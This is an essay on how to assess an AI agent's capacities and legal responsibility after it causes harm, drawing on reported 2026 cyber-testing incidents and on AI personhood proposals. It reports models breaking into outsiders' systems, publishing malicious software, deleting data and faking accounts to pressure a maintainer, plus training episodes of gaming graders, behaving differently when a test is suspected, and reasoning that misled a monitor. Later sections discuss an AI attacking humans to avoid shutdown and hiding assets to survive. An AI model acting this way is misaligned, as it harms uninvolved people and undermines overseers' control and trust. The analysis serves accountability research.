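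## Assessing an AI agent's capacities after it causes harm

A parent who lends a car to a child is at fault only if the child was reckless and the parent had reason to know it. Teachers and neighbors can testify about the child, but someone investigating an AI agent has to rely on logs, test results and, if the developer kept one, a working copy of the model.

Brink's account of responsibility supplies questions about understanding, control and opportunity, and *Roper* adds susceptibility to others and the capacity for change. For an AI agent they come to something like this list, which no court or regulator has adopted:

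| Question | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agent tell about its situation? | Fresh copies of the model judge the same information | The question points out what the agent overlooked |
| Did it recognize the harm? | Its written reasoning, and its answers when someone interrupts the task | Answers change with the wording |
| Could it have refrained? | Replays with a clearer warning or a way out | No replay matches the original exactly |
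| How easily did others sway it? | Simulations with notes from other agents, and records of its training | The one version that gave in had special training |
| Can anyone correct it? | Retrained or newer versions face the same scenario | They may behave well because they suspect a test |

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Much of the evidence comes from a series of accidents in 2026, when models broke into real computers during tests of their hacking ability. In these "capture-the-flag" tests, a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden data.

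Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September. According to the instructions, its models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
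- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model broke into an outside system after its assigned target shut down. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. The command for giving up didn't work, and the model eventually broke into a stranger's machine.

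The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

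### What the agent could tell

During the Anthropic incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether it could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of information it had received, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified about 1 percent as such signs. It described 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

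So the model had the ability and didn't use it. But some of the difference may come from the question itself. The fresh copies only had to decide whether something was real, while the original was busy with a task and nobody had asked it that question.

Consistency matters as much as ability, because an agent makes so many decisions. An agent that judged each situation correctly 98 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get through 100 judgments without a mistake only about 13 percent of the time. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its incident, and its errors were not independent, because once it had decided that the internet was simulated, it interpreted later evidence to fit that belief.

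The result of any test also depends on how much computing power the tester allows. UK AISI has found that raising the usual limits changes an agent's measured capability, so an investigator should use the limits that applied when the agent caused the harm.

### Whether it recognized the harm

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the UK AISI incident for the institute. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or stopped it and asked it questions.

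After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question, because the researchers found a clear gap between answers and behavior in just three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

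Anthropic's researchers had the same difficulty. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Opus 4.7 usually said that it had permission to enter the real company's system, but when asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. A model that changes its answer after a pointed question may only be agreeing with the questioner, as some children do with police.

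An agent's written reasoning can also mislead in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models made about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that he or she was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was fake, although the date was correct.

An AI agent's reasoning can persuade whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when the researchers removed the reasoning. An investigator would do well to look at the actions before reading the reasoning.

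### The comparison with adolescents

A model that labels an attack harmful and then carries it out looks something like a 16-year-old who can reason roughly as well as an adult but has less self-control. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI makes this comparison, and it applies only to the outward pattern of showing good judgment when asked but behaving worse during a task.

The causes are probably different. Adolescents' self-control is weakest when they are excited or with friends, and nobody has shown that anything comparable happened to Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish the task. They also suggest that training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They had too little information about the training to test either idea.

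Most teenagers also improve just by growing older, but a model stays as it is until its developer changes it. Making a model more capable doesn't necessarily help. Mythos 5, for example, gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company.

The gap could make a model either less or more to blame. On the capacity view, a boy who knows better but can't stop himself is less to blame than an adult. But someone who knows that an act will hurt a stranger, could stop, and does it anyway is more to blame than someone who never realized. Anthropic calls the models' conduct reckless, meaning they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a risk, so a court would have to decide what the model was aware of and whether it could have held back before adopting Anthropic's word.

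### Replaying the decision

Investigators can replay an AI agent's decision many times, which a judge cannot do with a juvenile's decision. They restore the agent's record up to a chosen moment, change one fact, and see whether the agent acts differently.

Anthropic's researchers used this method to test whether Mythos 5 could have refrained. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model much more likely to say it was real (up from about 11 percent of the time to 88 percent at one key decision), but it went ahead about as often as before. Telling it outright that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, though in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

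Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when a reminder to leave outside systems alone came immediately before its turn, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between.

In unmodified replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system about 69 percent of the time. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already knew. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to about 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining actions read from the system without altering anything. An explicit message from the operator cut the rate to zero. So Opus 4.7 seems to have been badly mistaken about whether it had permission, while Mythos 5 disregarded evidence that would have stopped a more careful agent. Criminal law often treats a mistake more leniently than disregard, and the two would have been harder to tell apart from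 the logs alone.

Replays can also test whether an agent would have stopped if it had been given the opportunity. The researchers gave the unreleased model a way to abandon its task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay that began when the model found its target gone, it took that option within four turns. This shifts some of the responsibility toward whoever designed the test without that option, much as *Roper* gave weight to the fact that a juvenile can't leave a bad home.

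### Thirty attacks in a hundred replays

Suppose investigators restore the bicycle shop's agent to the moment before it guessed the password, run 100 replays, and see it break in 30 times. (The figures are invented.) The observed rate is 30 percent, but another 100 replays would probably give a slightly different one. A standard formula for the range of plausible true rates is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

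where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of replays and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With 0.3 and 100, the range is roughly 22 to 40 percent.

By the same formula, when Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays, its true attack rate could still have been as low as about 87 percent. When it attacked in three of 25, the rate could have been anywhere from about 4 to 30 percent.

More replays would narrow the range, but they wouldn't show why the agent broke into the shop the first time. In some of the 30 attacks it might have mistaken the shop for one of the marketing firm's clients, and in others it might have noticed that the system was private and carried on. Either could explain the original break-in. Explaining that act from replays of one agent is another group-to-individual inference, like drawing conclusions about one teenager from a population of teenagers.

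The 70 replays without an attack are also hard to interpret. The same model, in almost the same position, often refrains. A defendant who behaved well in 70 of 100 identical situations would seem to have had the necessary self-control. But the replays may differ only because the software picks words partly at random, which Keshet does not count as choosing.

Chance can also make an agent look better. The unreleased model got some credit for stopping when it recognized a real company. When Anthropic's researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so its restraint may have been luck.

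Replays are not exact copies either. Investigators can't let the agent attack real people again, so other models usually simulate the outside world's responses. The restored record also contains everything the agent had already done, which may make it more likely to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues also had to change their starting point before running any experiments. They replaced misleading words in the model's own summary, such as "personas" for real people, with neutral ones.

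Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, as neuroscientists scan a brain. One tool translates this activity into words. Mythos 5's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them the tool's output contained some indication that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes fabricated.

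### Whether others swayed it

In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a model worked alone, so the logs contain no evidence of pressure from other agents. The company later built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, in which a model could find notes from other agents explaining what to do. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring did so in 38 percent of runs.

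The program that grades a model in training can influence it too. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for episodes in which the model had used an argument to get around a rule. In 42 percent of these episodes, it reasoned that the tests wouldn't check, and in about 16 percent it gave the answer it guessed was in the answer key.

An agent that tries to satisfy an imagined grader is less like a teenager giving in to friends than like a pupil who writes what the examiner wants to read. Such episodes made up only about 2 to 3 percent of the training, and none was nearly as serious as the real incident. But if an agent did harm for this reason, the influence would have come from the company that trained it. An imagined grader, unlike a teenager's friends, has no mind of its own and cannot share the blame.

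### Newer versions and suspected tests

A developer can retrain a model within months, whereas courts usually have to wait years to see whether a young offender changes. Results so far suggest that at least some of these faults can be corrected. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 from the same point midway through training and gave one of them more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released version about 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. The experiment is therefore also evidence about the developer's care.

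Järviniemi and colleagues compared eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's newer models had become better at noticing tests, so their improved conduct may not mean that they had reformed. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, while the newer models did so much more often. A court's psychologist faces the same doubt about a boy who behaves perfectly during an assessment, but can ask his mother how he behaves at home.

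A model can also look worse than it is if it suspects that the responses it gets are fabricated. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated this in 89 percent of runs, and it might have been more careful if it had believed it was dealing with a real person. Even so, the attacks were outside its instructions, and models also call responses fabricated when they are real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

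An investigator also has to assess the version of the agent that caused the harm. A finding about Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence of what Mythos 5 could do in July, and the same model may behave differently with other instructions, tools or safeguards. Anthropic, for example, had switched off its usual protections against hacking for the tests, and believes they would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The version that did the damage may no longer be running anywhere, whereas a 17-year-old is still the person who committed the crime at 16.

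### Who should do the measuring

The developer has the model, the logs and the expertise to assess the agent, but it also has a stake in the result. It would gain from a low score if low capacity excused it on the ground that nobody could have expected such a blunder, and from a high score if the law let blame pass to a sufficiently capable agent. California's AB 316 bars the defense that the agent acted autonomously but leaves room to argue about foreseeability, so developers there already have a reason to prefer a low score.

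In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. The correction was against the company's interest, which makes its later findings more credible, but the public had the more flattering account for about six weeks.

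Government testers can have a stake too, because a tester whose setup contributed to the behavior looks better if the fault lies in the model. The Record quotes UK AISI as saying that its design choices enabled the behavior "to some degree". Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive methods.

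The two investigations were also not fully separate, because the institute and Anthropic shared findings while they worked. Järviniemi and colleagues used Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the models they were testing, to run their simulations and classify the results. There is no sign that this distorted anything, but a court would not let a defendant's close relative assess the defendant's competence.

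How an assessment defines harmful action matters as much as whether the assessor is independent. The institute's figure for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3 percent, while Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in 33 percent of runs in its own simulation of similar exercises. The figures are compatible because Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including faking an identity, and designed its simulation to provoke them. But they differ by a factor of about 100, and a lawyer, if allowed to, could choose whichever one helped the case after the fact.

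Both bodies have since brought in METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's agreement, initially for eight weeks, gives METR transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. This is closer to what a court would need, though METR still depends on the access the developer agreed to give.

In a lawsuit, a judge could appoint a neutral examiner, as juvenile courts already appoint psychologists. Before seeing any results, the examiner would decide what counts as an attack, which facts to vary and how many replays to run. Each side could then repeat the tests. The developer would need to keep the version of the agent that acted, along with its instructions and logs. If a party deliberately destroys evidence, American courts can already let jurors assume that it would have hurt that party's case, and they could apply the same rule to a deleted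 model.

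## Assigning duties, sanctions and rights to AI agents by degree

Suppose a neutral examiner finds that the marketing firm's agent, which intruded on the bicycle shop's system, could tell that the system was private and could have stopped. Under present law, that finding matters only to the shop's case against the firm or the developer. It would affect the agent's own legal position only if a legislature gave AI agents duties, rights or both, and decided how much ability each duty or right requires.

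### Four combinations of duties and rights

AI agents today, like bicycles, have neither duties nor rights. Courts sometimes name an object as the defendant without accusing it of wrongdoing, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that this practice only lets a court decide who gets the goods when the owner is absent or unknown.

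Infants have rights but no duties. A newborn, for example, can inherit a house but can't break the law. Adults and corporations have both rights and duties.

Slavery is the closest human example of duties without rights, and an uncomfortable precedent for giving AI agents duties alone. Courts in the American South tried enslaved people for crimes, but the law did not let them own property, make contracts or, with few exceptions, sue. Chesterman (2026) warns in *From Slaves to Synths?* that equating AI with oppressed people risks trivializing human rights and overlooks the difference between sentience and simulation. Slavery was monstrous because of what it did to people, so it is a reason not to give AI agents duties without rights only if those agents can be harmed.

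Some legal persons have more rights and duties than others. A 16-year-old, for example, can own a car but can usually cancel a contract to buy one. In a 2015 case about chimpanzees, a New York judge wrote that there is no "in-between" position of personhood in law, which may be true of whether an entity counts as a person at all.

### Duties without rights

O'Keefe wants AI agents to refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. A court could decide whether an order is illegal by asking whether a human who carried it out would have broken the law. O'Keefe calls this the Fictive Approach, and legislators already use something like it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that recent statutes in California and New York refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

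O'Keefe thinks the comparison with humans will stop working. An agent may soon be able to copy itself, erase its own memory or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The comparison also doesn't work for rules written only for AI, because no human could break them. If agents had real duties, a court could also treat an agent's conduct as a tort and make its employer pay, which current law doesn't allow in the bicycle shop's case.

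This last advantage is modest, because a legislature could make companies pay whenever their agents do something that would be a tort if a human did it. O'Keefe accepts this but thinks that giving agents real duties would make this extra change unnecessary.

The duties O'Keefe describes don't depend on an agent's abilities, but a duty only helps if the agent can follow it. In the replays of the UK AISI incident, strong evidence that the target was a real person didn't stop Mythos 5, but an explicit instruction not to attack usually did. An agent like that might ignore a general duty to avoid harming strangers but obey a specific rule in its instructions.

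O'Keefe takes no position on whether AI agents should have rights. Once the law recognizes that an agent has duties, adding rights would be easier, but nothing would compel a legislature to add them.

### Contract and property rights for human safety

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would start by giving AI systems rights, in order to protect humans. Their 2024 article "AI Rights for Human Safety" is about future systems that can carry out long-term plans and have goals that people don't share. People would have a reason to shut down or retrain such a system before it became dangerous, which would give the system a reason to act first.

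Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. In this version, with invented numbers, the first figure in each pair is what humans get and the second is what the AI gets:

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both attack and get 1, although both would have had 3 if they had held back.

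Suppose the AI can make enforceable contracts, keep what it earns and sue anyone who cheats it. If trade is worth 2 to each side, each gets 5 when both hold back, which is more than the 4 from a surprise attack. Neither side then has a reason to break the peace unless it expects the other to attack, in which case it still does better by attacking first. Trade therefore makes peace stable but doesn't guarantee it.

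Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little for human safety. They think trade works better because it can happen in many small exchanges, where each side risks little and learns whether the other keeps its word.

The result depends on the payoffs. If a much stronger AI could get 6 by taking everything, trade worth 2 would not deter it, and property rights might help it become that strong. The argument also doesn't fit the agents in the 2026 incidents, which pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and weren't bargaining for anything.

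### Whether autonomy should protect the developer

If an agent gains legal status as it becomes more capable, its developer may become less liable. A corporation's shareholders usually don't have to pay its debts, because the corporation is a separate legal person. Legal personhood for an AI system could protect its developer in the same way.

The online essay *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* discusses a proposal by the law professor Nadia Banteka (the title misspells her name). It compares an attack in which a current model gives a user instructions for taking down a power grid with one in which a future model takes down the grid by itself. If personhood grows with autonomy, the developer would be liable for the first attack but not the second, which would give developers a reason to release the most autonomous systems they could build.

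Banteka would therefore invert the scale. The more autonomous, aware or intentional an AI system is, the fewer rights and duties of its own it would have, and the more responsibility its developer would bear.

This removes the worst incentive. But on the essay's reading, the developer would not be liable when the simpler model gives the advice, which is odd because developers can foresee and control simple systems best. The sounder part of the proposal is that a developer's liability should not fall as a system's autonomy rises, and a legislature can adopt that part without giving simple systems any legal status.

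Parents become less responsible for a child as it grows more independent, because they gradually lose the right to control the child and the child becomes able to earn money and answer for its own conduct. Neither reason applies to a developer that can still retrain or withdraw its model and continues to profit from it.

The case for holding the developer responsible is weaker once no one controls the system. The essay asks who would pay if the developer were bankrupt, unknown or itself an AI. It also suggests that an escaped system might take more risks because its developer would pay for the damage, though this assumes that the system cares who pays.

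### Legal identity and companies run by AI

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates corporations and can abolish them, but human beings exist independently of the law, which merely recognizes them. International law calls this recognition "legal identity", and a registrar usually grants it by recording a birth. Legal identity brings basic rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery.

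Only "suitably advanced, suitably individuated" future AI systems would be candidates for personhood. Alexander and colleagues argue that treating such systems as objects could make the law incoherent, for example if people wanted to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance. The inheritance example is weak, because people already leave money in trust for the care of their pets, which are not legal persons.

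Deciding what counts as one individual is also hard. A registrar can record each human birth, but the attack on Hugging Face allegedly involved hundreds of agents, many of which may have been copies of the same model. If each session is a person, most of these persons would exist for only minutes. If the model is the person, a court that shuts it down for one session's crime may cut off millions of people who use it harmlessly. O'Keefe expects that the law may need a rule for when several copies count as one actor.

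Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes to avoid some of this difficulty by having an AI system act through an operating company with a limited purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. The operating company could own property, sign contracts and appear in court. The holding company would bear the ultimate liability, and the state could withdraw the arrangement if it failed. According to Brensing, a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

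Since humans would still have control and ultimately pay, this arrangement looks much like an ordinary subsidiary that happens to use AI. The main benefit for a victim would be the practical one of having a single named defendant with its own accounts.

The proposals differ on what triggers a step, who checks it and who pays. (Some of these entries are inferences from how a proposal would work.)

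| Proposal | What triggers a step | Who checks | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe: duties only | A law that imposes duties, with no test of ability | Courts, when a case arises | Whoever the agent works for |
| Salib and Goldstein: economic rights | Ability to pursue long-term goals and trade | The legislature that grants the rights | The AI, from what it owns |
| Banteka: inverted scale | More autonomy, awareness or intention, which narrows the AI's status | Courts | The developer, increasingly |
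| Alexander and colleagues: legal identity | An advanced and individuated system | A registrar, as with births | The AI, as a person |
| Brensing: operating companies | Registration, then more freedom as trust grows | The holding company and regulators | The operating company, then the holding company |

Whoever checks a model's autonomy will depend partly on tests that developers can influence, and under Banteka's scale developers would want their models to seem less autonomous than they are. The gap between UK AISI's and Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.1 suggests that developers would have considerable freedom to choose a favorable test.

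### Treating the developer as a parent

A legislature could also take the comparison with children literally and treat an AI system as a minor and its developer as its parent. New York law shows what that would involve.

Parents in New York must provide food, clothing, shelter and education, and must not let a child's physical or emotional health suffer through lack of care. If developers had the same duties to their models, food and shelter might mean electricity and computing power, and a developer whose training methods caused lasting distress might be guilty of neglect. Developers would also have trouble offering models to customers, because New York forbids most employment of children under fourteen and few models stay in service for five years, let alone long enough to reach that age.

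These results are absurd, mainly because the rules assume a child who can be hungry, frightened or exploited. If an AI system had similar interests to protect, its developer would be a poor guardian, because a guardian has to put the child's interests first and a developer earns money from the system's work. A court would have to appoint someone independent.

The age of majority doesn't transfer to AI agents either, because they have no equivalent of age. If a test were used instead, passing it might end the developer's liability, which would give the developer a reason to declare the model an adult as early as possible.

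The rules on entrusting something dangerous to a child remain a better guide for developers, partly because they don't depend on whether the child has interests. New York's rule comes from *Nolechek v. Gesuale* (1978). A father had let his 16-year-old son ride a motorcycle without a license, and the boy died when he hit a steel cable. The state's highest court held that parents must protect other people from a child's careless use of a dangerous instrument, at least when the parents know about the use and can control it.

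### What a sanction could do to an AI

In 2015, Swiss police seized an AI program called Random Darknet Shopper, along with its purchases. The program was an art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace, and it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use this case to introduce a harder one, in which a program that buys supplies for college dorms starts buying Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call this a "Hard AI Crime" because no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability.

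A court could censure the program, reprogram it or deactivate it. Deactivation protects the public much as prison does, provided no copies are still running. Reprogramming resembles rehabilitation and might work better than rehabilitation does with people, if the improvement from Mythos 5 to its successor was real.

But a regulator could order either measure for safety reasons, as it might recall a car with bad brakes, without finding anyone guilty. Punishment would add public condemnation and a threat to others. As with the teenagers in *Roper*, the threat would influence an AI only if it considered the penalty beforehand, and the penalty would also have to matter to its goals. The threat might influence developers, who would lose a valuable product, but fining them would do this more directly.

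Abbott and Sarch don't think the usual objection, that a machine can't have a guilty mind, rules out punishing AI, because the law already convicts corporations and some offenses require no guilty mind. They reject punishment because of its drawbacks, including "spillover", when a penalty hurts innocent people such as the system's users, and "rights creep", when punishing AI leads to demands that it receive rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people and potentially wider civil liability.

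The law professor Ying Hu would hold robots criminally liable if they can make significant moral decisions, can communicate those decisions to humans and are permitted to act without immediate supervision. The last condition depends on whoever deploys the robot, not on the robot's abilities, so a company could keep its robot exempt by assigning someone to supervise it.

### When the agent has no money

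A court can order an AI agent to pay damages, but the order is worthless if the agent owns nothing. In Chesterman's example, a self-driving car is its own legal person, so the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car.

Limited assets also weaken the incentive to be careful. Learned Hand's test compares a precaution's cost (B) with the full expected loss (P × L). But a company that can lose only its assets (A) has a financial reason to take the precaution only if

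$$B < P \times \min(A, L)$$

Suppose the agent running the boiler now acts through a company with $10,000. An inspection still costs $200, and skipping it still carries a 1 percent risk of a $50,000 flood. The company can lose at most $10,000, so its expected loss is $100, and it saves money by skipping the inspection. The inspection would pay for itself only if the company had more than $20,000, and even then a flood could leave the shop owner almost $30,000 short.

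Ancient Rome had a similar arrangement. An enslaved person could not be a legal person but could trade with a fund called the *peculium*, and the master's liability for those dealings was usually limited to the fund's value. Some scholars have suggested a similar fund for AI agents. It would give victims money to claim against, but it would also protect the owner, who decides how much to put in.

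The economist Gillian Hadfield and her co-author Andrew Koh, whom Brensing quotes, write that agents that can be sued would need assets that a court could seize. A legislature could therefore require a minimum amount of capital or insurance, or make the parent company cover any shortfall. Chesterman thinks that most states could grant AI personhood but none has to, and that all should refrain for now. He would instead require financial security, strict oversight and traceable code. This is better for victims, because it gives them a source of compensation and still lets them sue the humans involved.

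### Argentina's non-human corporations

Argentina's government has proposed the most ambitious law of this kind. In May 2026 it sent Congress a bill that would allow "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots could run, with or without human shareholders. These corporations could sign contracts and hold assets.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that the bill still relies on people. Even its most autonomous type of company needs a human legal representative and, when it is formed, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations. That would not obviously help someone the company injured years later.

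The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan in the *Financial Times*. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* also quotes an AI specialist who called combining such companies with full deregulation "programmed impunity". President Javier Milei replied to Harari in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026). He argued that if AI-run companies are riskier, victims need identifiable assets to claim against even more, and that he would rather have such a claim than no protection at all.

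But even without the new company, a victim could try to sue the people who set up the AI and profited from it. The company leaves victims better off only if its assets are worth more than the claims that limited liability takes away, and a founder who expects lawsuits has a reason to keep those assets small.

Milei also noticed a tension in Harari's case. Harari objects that nobody can send an AI to prison, but also thinks an AI would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. Milei concluded that AI companies may be more cautious than human ones. This is a fair reply to Harari, but an AI that wanted above all to survive might hide its losses or move its assets, and one that cared only about its task might not mind bankruptcy.

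The bill has progressed slowly. Senators revived the committee debate in August despite criticism of the minister behind the bill, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that specialists who addressed the committee disagreed about the bill. It had still not become law on September 27, when ABC Color published experts' warnings about it in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). El Mostrador's version of the story, *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026), adds that Milei had promised AI companies "limited liability" at the United Nations that week. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies,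 but its title includes "human responsibility".

### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states, including Idaho and Utah, have instead denied AI legal personhood. North Dakota excludes AI from its legal definition of a person. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property, managing companies or marrying, and hold humans responsible for harm the systems cause.

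These laws prevent a company from using an AI person to avoid liability. But denying AI agents personhood doesn't by itself compensate anyone, since the bicycle shop would still have to prove its case against the firm or the developer. The laws may also block duties for AI agents that their supporters didn't intend to block. O'Keefe doesn't regard an agent with duties but no rights as a person, but a judge who thought that any holder of duties was a person would have to reject those duties.

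A legislature can decide whether an AI system is a legal person, but declaring the system nonsentient doesn't make it so. Ohio's proposed declaration would make it harder for courts to respond if evidence of sentience ever appeared.

### Applying the test from *Gault*

The cases that followed *Gault* suggest comparing what the accused can lose with the safeguards available. Suppose a legislature gives AI agents duties and lets courts delete agents that break them, without notice, a lawyer or a chance to reply. This procedure would resemble Gerald Gault's hearing, but Gerald stood to lose up to six years of his freedom, whereas an agent can lose something only if it has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it. Deleting an agent without interests would not be unfair to it.

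A hearing might still be useful to humans. A company that depends on the agent should be able to object before a court orders its deletion. The public also needs the court to identify the right agent, because otherwise the one that did the damage will keep running. American corporations have a right to due process for much the same reason. Seizing a corporation's property without a hearing can hurt its owners and employees, even though nobody thinks the corporation itself suffers.

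Rights granted for human benefit can end when they stop benefiting humans. If Salib and Goldstein are wrong about trade, a legislature could repeal the property rights of an AI that has no interests without wronging it. The legislature would owe an AI that does have interests a justification and a fair way to object. Likewise, Gerald's right to question Mrs. Cook didn't depend on its usefulness to Arizona.

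Which rights should come first also depends on the reason for granting them. Contract and property rights may come first if the goal is human safety, but an AI that could suffer would first need protection from suffering, whether or not it could trade. Rights of that kind shouldn't depend on ability, because a very capable agent might have no interests at all and a much simpler system might have some. The law already protects infants from harm, though they can do almost nothing for themselves.

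Nobody has a reliable test for such interests, so it makes sense to prefer reversible sanctions. A court could order a developer to take a model out of service and store it instead of deleting it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storage costs little, keeps the evidence for a later trial and lets a court correct a mistake. Retraining is also reversible, but only if someone keeps the earlier version.
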